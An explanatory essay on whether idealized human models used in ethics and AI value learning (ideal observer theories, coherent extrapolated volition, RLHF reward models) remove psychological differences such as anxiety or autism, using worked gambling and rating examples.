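# Does removing psychological variation from idealized human models preserve human values?

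## What does it mean to remove psychological variation from a model of human values?

An idealized human model is a corrected description of a person, or of people in general, that is used to say what humans value. The corrected person may know more than the real one, choose more consistently or have better mental health. Philosophers build such models to define what is good for someone, and AI researchers build them to decide what an AI system should aim at. Psychological variation means the lasting differences between people in temperament, mood, thinking and motivation, some of which carry a psychiatric diagnosis. Correcting the description removes much of this variation, and the question here is whether it also removes anything that people value.

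A gambling experiment shows the difficulty on a small scale. In *Enhanced Risk Aversion, But Not Loss Aversion, in Unmedicated Pathological Anxiety*, Charpentier, Aylward and colleagues (2017) gave 25 people with generalized anxiety disorder and 23 healthy controls nearly 300 choices each between a sure sum and a 50–50 gamble. Some gambles risked a loss. Others offered either a win or nothing, so refusing them had to come from dislike of uncertainty rather than of loss. The anxious group was more averse to uncertainty than the controls, but about equally averse to losses.

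The researchers assumed that a sum of money is worth that sum raised to a power, ρ, which differs from person to person. Suppose someone can choose between a sure £4 and an even chance of £10 or nothing. If their ρ is 1, the gamble is worth half of 10, which is 5, and the sure sum is worth 4, so they gamble. If their ρ is 0.5, the gamble is worth half the square root of 10, about 1.58, and the sure sum is worth 2, so they take the £4.

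An anxious participant, Ruth, might refuse that gamble every time. A modeller who wants to record what Ruth values must decide whether her refusals reflect those values. A ρ of 0.5 may describe how much money matters to her, in which case she chooses well by her own standards and an assistant acting for her should take the £4. Or anxiety may be keeping her from choosing what she wants, in which case the assistant should gamble. The equation is consistent with both interpretations. ρ belongs to the part that describes what the options are worth to the person, and a separate parameter covers inconsistent choices. Yet Charpentier and colleagues call the result an avoidance bias and suggest that therapy should aim to reduce sensitivity to risk.

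Eight years later, Ferrari, Alexander and Seriès (2025), in *Risk and Loss Aversion and Attitude to COVID and Vaccines*, ran a version of the task online with 115 people from outside the clinic and found the opposite pattern, with more anxious participants more averse to losses but no more averse to risk. Their paper, too, refers to "impaired decision-making". It is therefore unsettled which quantity in the model goes with anxiety, and neither experiment could show that the difference between more and less anxious people is a mistake.

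More choices of the same kind would not settle whether Ruth pursues safety competently or money incompetently. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) split a person into a set of goals and a "planner", the process, biases included, that turns goals into actions. They proved that for any behaviour and any goals, some planner connects the two. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because some absurd explanations are as simple as the sensible ones. In one of these, a person wants the opposite of everything she appears to want and always chooses the actions that serve her goals worst. Every idealized human model therefore has to include assumptions about what counts as an error, made on grounds other than the choices themselves.

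### Four ways of removing variation

Many of these models now come from preference learning, which means inferring what people want from their choices or ratings, usually with a statistical model of their errors. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare an AI system's answers. Developers fit a reward model to the comparisons, then train the system to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

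The most obvious way to lose Ruth's preferences is to average them with other people's. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that applied alignment methods typically pool preferences across individuals. Suppose half of a group has a ρ of 1 and the other half has Ruth's 0.5. The average is 0.75. To a person with that ρ, the gamble is worth 2.81 and the sure £4 is worth 2.83, so she would hardly care which she got, even though every real member of the group has a clear preference.

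A modeller can also treat departures from a pattern as error, whether the pattern is a theory of rational choice or just what most people do. The usual rule for this is Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice c is proportional to exp(β × U(c)), where U(c) is how much the person expects to gain from it. At β = 0 people choose at random, and as β grows they pick the best option more reliably. If the modeller takes U from what most people seem to want and fits only β to Ruth, the rule can never predict that she refuses the "better" option more than half the time, so at best it treats her steady refusals as random.

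Correcting traits judged disordered is different because the modeller accepts that Ruth's choices express a stable disposition and changes the disposition. He gives her the ρ of the healthy controls and asks what she would then choose. A therapist might aim at the same change, but the patient has usually asked for it, while nobody has asked Ruth whether she wants it. The judgment that a trait is disordered can also be disputed. *Human Cognitive Diversity* (2024), a philosophical essay, counts autism and ADHD as part of normal human cognitive diversity and objects to any idea of human nature that declares certain traits normal or essential for being fully human.

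Finally, a modeller can idealize each person separately and keep only what the idealized people agree on. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) works this way. It is the proposal that an AI do what people would agree in wanting if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) allowed that most fine details of individuals might "just add to spread", making the result less predictable. Ruth's caution could pass every test for error and disorder and still be dropped because too few others share it.

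One method can do several of these things at once. For example, a developer who fits a single reward model to many people's ratings averages those ratings and treats the remaining disagreement as noise.

### Errors, moods, traits and conditions

Removing some psychological variation is clearly right. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit and regretting each cigarette. This smoking is a choice error, a choice that departs from what the chooser wants, and a model that recorded it as a value would be wrong about this person. The error is also systematic, so a longer record of the person's choices only strengthens the false impression that they want to smoke.

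Inconsistency is weaker evidence of error than it looks. *A tutorial on learning from preferences and choices with Gaussian Processes* (2024) lists three common sources of it: the options may be too similar for the person to tell apart, noise may distort the choice or its measurement, or the person may be judging by more than one standard. Someone who prefers the warmer of two rooms by one standard and the cooler by another may contradict herself without making a mistake. A model that removes the contradiction leaves out one of the two things she wants.

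Modellers need to distinguish passing moods from lasting dispositions, as psychologists do when they measure "state" and "trait" anxiety separately. The two can even be linked to opposite behaviour. *Directed exploration is elevated in affective disorders* (Li, Lavalley and colleagues, 2024) compared 61 people who had depression, an anxiety disorder or both with 58 healthy people on a task that rewards both using a known option and trying an unknown one. The people with disorders did more directed exploration, meaning they chose options in order to learn about them. Inducing passing anxiety through unpleasant bodily sensations reduced this exploration. A modeller who "corrects for anxiety" without specifying which kind may therefore shift the estimate in the wrong direction.

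Stable personality traits change slowly over years, if at all. Psychologists commonly describe them by the Big Five dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (a proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions). These traits are partly heritable. Heritability is the share of the differences in a trait within a population that is associated with genetic differences. A heritability of one half therefore doesn't mean that half of Ruth's anxiety comes from her genes, that her anxiety is good for her, or that it can't be changed. Heritable variation in personality is still an evolutionary puzzle. *Specialised minds*, a paper on the evolution of personality and psychopathology, notes that traditional theory expects selection to spread a useful heritable variant to everyone and eliminate a harmful one.

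The boundary between an anxiety disorder and an anxious personality is partly a product of method. Charpentier and colleagues screened volunteers with a trait-anxiety questionnaire and followed up those who scored above 50, as prospective patients, or below 35, as prospective controls. This excluded the people in between, who might have shown how one group shades into the other. *A causal role of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex in regulating anticipated regret*, a study of how anxious people handle regret, acknowledges that trait anxiety is continuous and that sorting people into groups divides it artificially. A modeller who plans to keep personality and remove disorder must therefore choose the point on a scale at which refusals like Ruth's stop counting as her own. The modeller must also decide how much to remove, since 13 of the 25 anxious participants were also in a major depressive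 episode.

### Three claims about why a trait matters

People who defend a trait often say that it matters to human values. They may mean that it helped its carriers' ancestors reproduce, that it shapes what a person who has it now cares about, or that a group that includes such people lives better or is better at discovering what is worth wanting. The first claim is historical, and evidence for it comes from genetics and the study of selection. Supporting the other two requires looking at what people with the trait care about and at how groups fare with and without them.

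A trait that evolved because it helped transmit genes may still be bad for the people who have it. Nesse (2023), a psychiatrist, writes in *Evolutionary psychiatry* that selection "maximizes gene transmission, at the expense of health and happiness". Nesse points to early adulthood in modern countries, when men die at three times the rate of women, partly because of competition for mates. Anxiety, too, can be a useful defence, even when catching one rare danger means many false alarms, but selection may still have set it at a level that benefits the genes and harms the anxious person.

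People seek rewards that used to go with reproductive success, rather than reproductive success itself. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, explains that animals evolved to seek such rewards because they cannot observe how their actions affect their lifetime reproduction. People like sweet food and company for their own sake, and go on liking them even where they no longer aid reproduction. Assuming that human goals roughly match what evolution selects for would make many biases easy to explain when inferring values from behaviour, but Armstrong and Mindermann reject this assumption as false.

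Some writers build directly on evolved function. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a forum post offered as an alternative to CEV, proposes to define "human values" for an AI by the evolved machinery behind people's moral intuitions. This is attractive because it would give a scientific account of when people go wrong. Its author disclaims any conclusion about what is morally right and lets people revise their evolved values on reflection. But making evolved intuitions the starting point for an AI's aims is already a choice about what the AI should serve, and the origin of those intuitions does not justify that choice on its own. An evolved origin may even count against a value. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, argue that alignment work has to address debunking arguments, which hold that natural selection shaped some human values in a way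 that undermines them.

It is also unsafe to infer that a trait is good for the group because it helps individuals reproduce. Individuals who sacrifice most for a group tend to leave the fewest offspring, so selection removes the tendency even where the group gains from it, and Nesse advises suspicion towards any explanation of a mental disorder by its benefit to a group. But his advice is about how traits arose, and worriers might make a committee wiser even if selection never favoured worry for that reason. A trait that came from a harmful mutation and helped no ancestor might still be inseparable from what its bearer loves.

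Even when a trait shapes what someone cares about, that person may wish it did not. Sotala gives the example of a fear of snakes that leads someone to turn down a trip to the zoo, then to dread any occasion where she might be invited to one, and then to dread whatever might lead to those occasions. The fear has changed much of what she seeks and avoids, and she might gladly be rid of all of it. The fear lacks endorsement, which is a person's approval, on reflection, of having a trait or desire. Ruth may or may not endorse her refusals, and we cannot tell from her choices between £4 and a gamble.

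### What "preserve" could mean

Suppose that ten people in a hundred share Ruth's caution and endorse it, while the other ninety would take the gamble. Preserving each person's values means that an assistant acting for Ruth takes the £4, while one acting for her less cautious neighbour gambles. Preserving the spread of values across people is a weaker requirement. A simulated population could meet it by including ten cautious people, even if they were not the same ten. That might be enough for a pollster but not for Ruth, whose assistant could then gamble on her behalf.

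Removing psychological variation could also change humanity's considered conclusions, which are what people would settle on after learning more and arguing it through. These conclusions might survive the loss of the ten cautious people if the ten would have come round to the majority view, but they might change for everybody if the ten would have noticed a danger that the ninety overlooked and persuaded the ninety to change their minds. An exact record of what each person wants today does not prevent this, because a trait can affect what people later find out without showing in what they want now.

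Proposals differ in which of these they try to protect. *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, in its author's replies to comments, limits "human values" to what the great majority share and leaves open what to do if 2–4% of people carry genetic variants that give them different values. CEV aims at a shared conclusion. If it drops Ruth's caution, Ruth loses something, but CEV fails by its own standard only if the others would have reached a different conclusion with people like Ruth among them.

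## How do theories of idealized judgment treat differences between people?

Philosophers described idealized judges long before anyone proposed CEV. Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) proposed that calling an act right means, roughly, that any ideal observer would approve of it. Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact and can picture all of them at once, as vividly as if they were in view. The observer is disinterested, with no wishes about particular people or things as such, and dispassionate, with no jealousy, personal hatred or similar emotions. It is also consistent and, in all other respects, "normal".

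Someone who knew everything and favoured nobody would still need feelings to approve of anything, and those feelings have to come from normal human psychology. But normal people differ, so a lot depends on what "normal" means. If it means average, the observer lacks Ruth's caution from the start. If it covers the whole healthy range, many observers qualify, some cautious and some bold, and Ruth's diagnosis may still exclude her.

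In *The Definition of an "Ideal Observer" Theory in Ethics* (1955), Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, argued that two people could meet all of Firth's conditions and still react differently to the same act, because reactions depend on temperament and upbringing as well as information. Two such observers might, for example, watch a father let his ten-year-old climb a tall tree. Both know exactly how likely the child is to fall, and neither has a stake in the matter. One is alarmed and disapproves, while the other is pleased by the child's nerve. Learning more facts would not make them agree. Since Firth's definition refers to what any ideal observer would feel, it implies that the father's act is neither right nor wrong. A defender of Firth can accept that, or can give up Firth's absolutism and say that acts are right only relative to a type of observer.

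Brandt's later book, *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), tests each person's desires separately instead of using a single observer. A desire is rational if it would survive "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly brings the relevant information to mind, as vividly as possible and at the moments when it could affect the desire. Brandt ruled out other kinds of influence, such as rewards, punishments and artificially induced relaxation. Desires are most likely to fail if they rest on false beliefs, untypical examples or early deprivation.

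Under this test Ruth would imagine, again and again, what winning £10 would be like and how little she would miss the £4. If she then started to gamble, her earlier refusals would count as irrational. If she still refused, Brandt would count her caution as rational, however anxious she was, and no one could calm her down first. Brandt accepted that some desires formed in childhood might never fade and would therefore count as rational.

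Brandt's test protects psychological variation much better than Firth's "normal" does, but it isn't as neutral as it looks. Therapists treat phobias by having patients imagine what they fear, repeatedly and vividly. Ruth's fear might therefore fade through habituation, without her learning anything new. And a desire that survived could still be one she would love to lose, since the test measures whether information can change a desire, not whether she endorses it.

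### Can one person judge very different lives?

Brandt's book helped inspire theories in which a person's good is whatever she would want for herself if she were fully informed. To compare a cautious life with a bold one, the informed person has to know what each is like to live. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), David Sobel argued that nobody could know this about every life open to them.

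Descriptions can't provide this knowledge, so the informed person must somehow experience the lives. If she lives them one after another and remembers them all, her memories change the later lives. Sobel's example is an Amish woman who does not know what else society could offer her. Her ignorance is part of what her life is like, and someone who remembers living in a city can't share it. If the informed person instead forgets each life when it ends and recovers all the memories together at the end, it is unclear what temperament she should have when she compares them. Her temperament could affect the comparison, since a calm judge might remember Ruth's anxious life as full of needless retreats and an anxious judge might remember the calm life as full of narrow escapes. Sobel also worried that a vastly better-informed self might see ordinary life much as a healthy person sees life with severe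 brain damage, and conclude that the real person would be better off dead.

Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) argues that people's traits affect what they notice and what they can imagine from the inside. A reckless man may read everything ever written about a quiet life and still fail to see what is good about it. An idealized adviser who could appreciate every kind of life would need a very different personality from his, and it is then hard to see why the adviser's preferences should have authority over the man's own.

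Neither objection rules out small corrections. We can know, without having lived every possible life, that Ruth would not drink from a glass if she knew it held petrol. But asking a corrected Ruth whether it is better to be anxious or calm is a problem, because her answer will depend on the temperament the modeller gave her.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, extends this doubt to the choice of procedure. He examines the view that something is valuable for a person because she would value it after some process of idealization. There are many such processes, and they lead to different values. Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists. An altruist who has not read it may regard it as brainwashing, even though she knows she would regard it as a revelation after reading it, so it is unclear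 whether her idealized self has read it.

Full information does not settle such cases, because a person who knows everything still has to decide between conflicting wants. Theorists therefore add qualities such as empathy, dispassion or freedom from bias, and each addition requires a value judgment. Carlsmith asks, "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?" Choosing the cool hour means choosing a mood that Ruth is seldom in.

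A modeller could let Ruth choose the procedure herself, but she may be torn about that too. Carlsmith also asks why a wish about one's desires should outrank the desires themselves. One of his characters, Harriet, wants her co-worker to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people would side with the wish, but both are desires, so favoring the wish needs some further reason. Asking what procedure Ruth would choose after idealization is circular. It also rules out little, since someone brainwashed into loving paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. Carlsmith concludes that people can trust different hypothetical versions of themselves to different degrees, but that they still have to decide for themselves what to value. This is workable for Ruth, who can ask what a calmer version of herself would do and then ignore the answer. But a developer who wants an AI to act on her idealized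 values has to fix a procedure before the AI can act.

### How CEV combines people

CEV is meant to leave even this choice to the people concerned. Yudkowsky first distinguishes what someone decides from their volition, which is what they want. Fred wants a diamond and chooses box A, but the diamond is in box B. If Fred "knew more", he would choose B, so his volition is B. If he "thought faster", he might use an extra week's reflection to find a much simpler way to get what he wants.

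The other two conditions in the definition affect personality. Suppose Fred wants to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. The AI would work out what Fred would want with less hatred, find that the plan would horrify him, and leave the murder out of his volition. This is what Yudkowsky means by people being more the people they wished they were. "Grown up farther together" means that the AI also predicts how people would influence one another, since nobody forms values in isolation.

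These conditions are more generous to Ruth than Firth's "normal", because CEV would reduce her anxiety only if she wished to be less anxious. Yudkowsky adds that a person's volition should include only the desires and aspects of personality that the person would want included, so the AI would check whether Fred wants a desire counted before working out what the extrapolated Fred wants. This order avoids some of the circularity that Carlsmith describes, but it does not help if Ruth is undecided about her caution.

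Yudkowsky uses three rough measures of how far an extrapolation can be trusted. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when someone has a 30% chance of wanting a banana tomorrow, depending on unforeseeable events. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when someone would refuse the banana if offered it and complain if not offered it. *Distance* is how hard it would be to explain the extrapolated wish to the person today, who would readily agree with it at a short distance but find it incomprehensible at a long one.

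These measures affect how much each person counts. Yudkowsky writes that a weak, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, unmuddled one held by 10%. He gives no formula, but this could happen if, for example, a preference's weight were the number of people who hold it multiplied by its strength and clarity, each scored from 0 to 1. In a group of 100, 60 people with a strength of 0.2 and a clarity of 0.5 would contribute 6 points, while 10 people who score 0.9 on both would contribute 8.1.

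Yudkowsky wants CEV to require less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, which might help a cautious minority. If ten people in a hundred strongly opposed a gamble with everyone's future, while most of the others mildly favoured it, the ten could stop it.

Giving less weight to muddled wants is harder to defend. People can have conflicting wants without being mistaken, and some people's wants are more settled than others'. If a woman who longs for both adventure and safety counts for less than a man who has never doubted what he wants, the method gives extra influence to people of his temperament. Learning more would resolve some of the muddle, but it might not resolve a real conflict between two things a person values.

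Some differences need no resolution. *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later restatement of CEV on the reference site Arbital, suggests that after extrapolation, nearly everyone might agree that they don't want to be turned into paperclips but still disagree about pizza toppings. The AI should then prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. Ruth's caution with her own £4 could be safe for the same reason, because an AI that acts only on agreement has no mandate to gamble for her. That does not help with decisions that affect everyone, such as how much risk humanity should take with a new technology, because people cannot each have their own answer.

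CEV also does not guarantee that minorities are protected. In the same document that introduces his rules about coherence, Yudkowsky worries that the rules would make it too hard for people to replace the programmers' first design with a better one. He reclassifies them as possible features of a pleasant future, so the starting procedure might not include them. He also says it is "a real possibility" that 80% of extrapolated humanity would vote to disenfranchise the other 20%, or to make sure that the minority grew up to be like the majority. He declines to rule this out in advance because doing so would impose the programmers' own morality on everyone else.

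### What CEV says about unusual people

Yudkowsky's remark that individual details may just add to spread comes in an answer about how accurately CEV must model people. Ideally, he would have a detailed model of every mind. But he wants to estimate the volition of a population, and he suggests that even very crude guesses about individuals might predict some of it correctly. He would like his own choices to play a part, because that would give him a sense of participation, but he guesses that CEV could work without this.

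Removing individual differences from a model would be reasonable if they were random and cancelled out, as errors do in an opinion poll. But differences may not cancel when people influence each other, and coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) explicitly includes that influence. A model that left out the few cautious people would also leave out the effect of their warnings about danger on everyone else.

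The most explicit removal of variation is in a fallback that Yudkowsky suggests for CEV. If the programmers looked at CEV's result and refused to go on, they could try extrapolating from "an idealized generic human" to work out what humanity should do. His other options include a generic human with an added push towards altruism, but also an imaginary civilization of "genetically diverse individuals" who are all unusually nice. He thinks that programmers who need more than about three attempts are incompetent. A model of a generic human would not include any particular person, such as Ruth, so the programmers could not use it to check whether she agreed.

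Yudkowsky also discusses minds that differ much more from the majority. If an AI extrapolated infants, or people with brain damage or Alzheimer's disease, entirely on their own terms, it might find that they did not want what others would consider a rescue. He fears that infants might grow into "autistic super-infants" and never become human in the usual sense. He imagines that humankind might define a range of acceptable starting minds and require everyone outside it to grow into it, or that a later civilization might see nothing wrong with letting such minds go their own way. He leaves the decision to the majority of extrapolated people, though he expects to side with those who would intervene. Calling the intervention a "rescue" partly assumes that an autistic adult needs to "grow into" something.

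### The argument that human minds are built alike

CEV is more promising if people have similar underlying psychology. In 2004 Yudkowsky pointed out that many disagreements rest on factual mistakes, and that wishes for the good of all reinforce each other while hatreds cancel out. Yudkowsky's *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* (2008) gives a biological argument for this shared psychology. Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, had made a similar argument in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990).

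The argument concerns complex adaptations, systems such as the eye that need many genes working together. *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives the example of an adaptation that needs six genes, each carried by 10% of people independently of the others. The chance that one person has all six is 0.1⁶, or one in a million.

Selection could hardly help such genes spread. A person who carries one of them has a 1 in 100,000 chance of carrying the other five. If the complete adaptation lets its owner raise 10% more children, each gene gives its carriers an average advantage of only 0.0001%, which is too small to outweigh the effects of chance. Even a person with all six would be unlikely to pass them all to a child. If she has one copy of each, a child has a 1 in 2 chance of inheriting any one of them from her and a 1 in 64 chance of having all six, unless the other parent supplies some.

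Complex adaptations therefore have to evolve step by step. The first gene spreads to nearly everyone because it is useful alone, then a second spreads because it improves on the first. By the time the system is elaborate, nearly everyone has it. Tooby and Cosmides explain that men and women can still have different reproductive systems because, with few exceptions, both sexes carry the genes for both systems, and a single genetic switch determines which set becomes active. They doubt that whole personality types rest on separate sets of genes, since reproduction would break up the sets.

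One commenter on the 2008 post objected that the rule is too strict. A gene can spread even if the gene it depends on is present in only 20% of people, provided it does no harm in the others. Selection for it is then only a fifth as strong, which may be enough. This is right for two genes, but selection weakens by a further factor with each additional gene, so the argument remains strong for very complex machinery. The argument is good evidence that Ruth has the same kind of mind as her neighbour.

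### Same machinery, different settings

It is much weaker evidence that Ruth and her neighbour want the same things. Suppose each of the same six genes is again carried by 10% of people, but now makes its carrier slightly more fearful whether or not the others are present. About 53% of people carry none of them, 35% carry one, and 11% carry two or more, so nearly half the population differs from the rest. Reproduction reshuffles these differences in every generation without removing them.

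Tooby and Cosmides accept this. They suppose that everyone has the same complex mechanism for aggression but that people inherit different thresholds for triggering it, so some have a "shorter fuse". They expect similar variation in tastes, talents, activity levels and nearly every other visible feature of the mind. Experience can also adjust such settings. In their account of sexual jealousy, a man who is less attractive than his wife may develop a lower threshold for suspicion, though his mechanism is the same as every other man's.

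They consider most inherited differences of this kind to be noise. In their view, much human genetic variety exists because it makes life harder for parasites, which adapt to the most common body chemistry, and differences in personality are mostly a side effect. Even if this is right about what selection favoured, it doesn't settle how much the differences matter to the people who have them.

Other critics gave variation a larger role. Some commenters on the 2008 post proposed that certain personality types persist because they do best when they are rare. Someone replying on a related forum two years later accepted that humans have had too little time in the past 50,000 years to evolve new complex adaptations, but stressed that small changes can spread quickly and have large effects. One example was dogs. Most breeds are at most a few centuries old, yet a border collie learns a new command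 after about five repetitions and a basset hound needs 80 or more. This shows that large differences in behaviour don't require new mental machinery, though it doesn't show how much human minds have changed, because breeders select far more harshly than nature usually does. The reply was mainly about differences between human populations, a far more contested subject, but the same point applies to differences between individuals within a population.

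Ruth's ρ of 0.5 and her bolder neighbour's ρ of 1 are both settings of this kind. A modeller who discovered only the equation they share would have found something universal, but he still wouldn't know what either of them wanted. He also couldn't tell how much Ruth values safety just from knowing how fear works.

### Do differences shrink or grow on reflection?

Psychological differences between people might stop affecting their values once they had thought long enough. Some readers believe that Yudkowsky's later writings on ethics require neurodiversity to make no difference to what people value on ideal reflection, except perhaps in psychopaths. He suggests that even some psychopaths might accept a pill to make them like other people. Others read him as claiming only that human values would end up in a small region of all possible values. They add that the 2004 design is supposed to shut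 down if people's wishes fail to cohere, which would be a strange precaution if he were certain they would cohere. Arbital supports this more modest reading, calling it unlikely that every human "embodies the same implicit moral questions".

The modest claim is also less useful, because human values might occupy a tiny part of the range possible for minds and still differ in every way that people care about. For example, a monk and a gambler have nearly identical values compared with a machine designed to maximize paperclips, but neither would let the other plan his life.

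A 2014 forum post, *CEV*, argues that extrapolation makes agreement harder to reach. A Marxist and a libertarian may treat their friends and colleagues similarly, because politeness and kindness depend more on character than on politics. If they were asked to redesign the universe, however, their ideologies would dominate, and each might design a world the other would find hellish. The post argues that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) moves people away from questions of everyday conduct and towards questions like how to redesign the universe. It suggests first finding what people agree on, then extrapolating that. One commenter replied that extrapolation should place people in concrete situations they could actually live through, where abstract ideals have less influence.

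Personality differences may matter more as the questions get larger, not less as the post assumes. Offered a sure £4 or an even chance of a prize, Ruth's neighbour gambles if the prize is above £8, while Ruth, given her ρ, gambles only if it is above £16. If the chance of winning falls to one in a hundred, her neighbour needs a prize above £400 and Ruth needs one above £40,000. The difference between them has grown from a factor of 2 to a factor of 100, though neither person has changed. The equation may not hold so far from the gambles in the experiment, but an AI deciding humanity's future would face choices at least as extreme, with small chances of enormous gains.

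In a 2024 essay, Carlsmith argues that small differences between moral outlooks can grow when someone applies them consistently and with great power, even if the outlooks agree about familiar cases. Two utilitarians may both want to feed the hungry and treat the sick. If one cares about happiness and the other only about preventing suffering, the first would fill the universe with blissful beings and the second might prefer it empty. AI researchers often warn that an AI with slightly wrong values would ruin the future if it pursued them hard enough. Carlsmith asks why this warning should not apply to other humans, who also have messy minds and resolve their inner conflicts in different ways. He calls the hope that they would converge on reflection a convenient empirical hypothesis that nobody has yet defended.

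He thinks a great many humans would do far better than a paperclip maximizer. Much of the apparent danger comes from imagining that one person's values will govern everything. In ordinary life, people with different values limit each other's power, and most never find out what their neighbours would do with absolute power. One commenter on the essay argued that if every difference in values were a threat, ordinary population growth would be one too, because it adds people who do not share ours.

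Nobody can yet run the extrapolation to see whether people's judgments would converge. The burden of proof falls on proposals that depend on convergence, because it is their justification for leaving people out. If people would diverge, a model of a generic human would give the wrong answer for many of them, with the largest errors when the stakes are highest.

### Keeping only what people share

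*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology* (December 2025) questions whether anyone can know if CEV's extrapolation settles on a single result, and its own proposal does not rely on that happening. The post bases human values on evolved intuitions, which it expects to give only a partial ordering of outcomes, meaning that some pairs are ranked and others are not. People's shared intuitions clearly reject killing all humans and favour fairness, but on many other questions they are weaker or absent, and individuals disagree.

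For example, Ruth and her neighbour can choose between a sure £4, an even chance of £10, and nothing. Both put "nothing" last, so the shared ordering ranks the other two options above it. They disagree about whether the £4 is better than the gamble, so the shared ordering doesn't rank those two against each other. Many complete sets of preferences fit such an ordering, and according to the post, some sets near the edge of what it allows would suit some people and not others.

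An AI built on this ordering would have good reason not to leave Ruth with nothing. This is an advantage over the generic human, who would have a definite view about the gamble and might impose it on her. But an assistant acting for Ruth still has to pick one of the two remaining options, and what she shares with everyone else doesn't determine which.

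## When does preference learning mistake a difference for an error?

Shared values leave open whether an assistant should take Ruth's £4 or gamble with it, so a developer may try to learn the answer from choices that she and other people have made. Most preference learning relies on the Boltzmann rule for this. With only two options, A and B, the rule makes the probability that someone chooses A

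1 / (1 + exp(−β(rA − rB)))

where rA and rB are the rewards, meaning how much the person values each option, and β is the consistency of the person's choices. If A is better by 1 and β is 1, she chooses A 73% of the time. If β is 3, she chooses it 95% of the time. Statisticians call this two-option version the Bradley–Terry model.

Choices reveal only the product of β and the difference in reward. A strong preference pursued carelessly can give the same percentages as a weak one pursued carefully. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) explain in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, adding the same amount to every reward doesn't change the percentages, so comparisons can show only differences in reward. Their version of the formula for RLHF leaves out β, which amounts to setting it to 1 for everybody.

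### How a minority turns into noise

Suppose 80 out of 100 people choose answer A 95% of the time, and the other 20 choose answer B 95% of the time. With β = 1, someone who chooses one answer 95% of the time values it ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.94, more than the other. Both groups therefore have clear and equally strong preferences for opposite answers.

If a developer pools the choices, A wins 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). The fitted difference in reward is then ln(0.77/0.23), or about 1.2. No one in either group has a preference of that size, and the average of the two groups' preferences is larger, at 0.8 × 2.94 − 0.2 × 2.94, or 1.77.

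The developer might instead apply the majority's difference of 2.94 to everyone and fit β to the pooled choices, which gives a β of about 0.4. The fitted model then represents everyone as preferring A but picking the wrong answer nearly a quarter of the time, because it counts the minority's preference as inconsistency shared by everyone.

Disagreements between raters can follow psychological differences. *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025) cites earlier studies in which autistic people preferred chatbots and robots that do not imitate humans, while other users can prefer humanlike ones. In interviews for *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?* (2026), autistic participants described style preferences that may differ from those of non-autistic users, including concise, unambiguous answers in a warm tone. If a reward model learns from pooled ratings without information about who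 gave them, it can treat a minority's consistent dislike of chatty answers as occasional mistakes by raters who share the majority's preference.

### Pulling unusual people towards the average

A developer can estimate each person's preferences separately, but there are usually too few answers from each person to do this well. Statisticians often deal with this by "shrinkage", which moves each person's estimate towards the group's:

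estimate = group mean + w × (personal average − group mean), with w = nτ² / (nτ² + σ²)

Here n is the number of answers the person gave, τ² is the variance of true preferences across people, and σ² is the variance of that person's answers around their true preference.

Suppose Ruth and Tom each answer four questions about caution, on a scale where the group mean is 0 and τ² is 1. Both average 2. Ruth's answers are fairly steady, with a σ² of 4, so w is 4/(4 + 4) = 0.5 and her estimate is 1. Tom's answers vary more, with a σ² of 16, so w is 4/(4 + 16) = 0.2 and his estimate is 0.4. Ruth's estimate is therefore moderately cautious and Tom's is nearly typical, although their answers have the same average. Estimates move furthest toward the group mean for unusual people who answer inconsistently. Tom's is 1.6 below his average, while the estimate for an equally inconsistent person with an average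 of 0.5 would be only 0.4 below.

There is good reason to shrink Tom's estimate, because four answers as variable as his are weak evidence and an average of 2 could easily be luck. Without shrinkage, the expected squared error for people whose answers vary this much is 16/4, or 4. Shrinkage cuts it to 0.8 on average across the group, but raises it to about 5.9 for someone whose true caution is 3. If caution follows a normal distribution, about one person in 70 is far enough from the mean that shrinkage increases their expected squared error.

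The formula treats every departure from Tom's average as error, whatever its cause. If he wants safety when he is low and adventure when he is well, the variation is evidence about what he wants, and the estimate of 0.4 doesn't describe him in either state. Collecting more answers would raise w and bring the estimate closer to his average of 2, but that average would still mix the two states.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the question

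Reversing the sign of β and of both rewards leaves every probability in the choice formula unchanged. A person who wants A and usually chooses it is therefore indistinguishable from one who wants B but usually chooses A against her own wishes. Modellers exclude the second person by requiring β to be positive, which is a sensible assumption but not one that the choices themselves justify.

This is a special case of Armstrong and Mindermann's result that any behaviour is compatible with any goals. Later arguments about separating values from errors often start from this result, which holds even if an observer already knows exactly what a person would do in every situation. Besides the explanation that Ruth acts against her own wishes, two other absurd explanations fit her behaviour. She may want nothing and just follow fixed habits, or she may want to do exactly what she does, so that she never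 makes a mistake.

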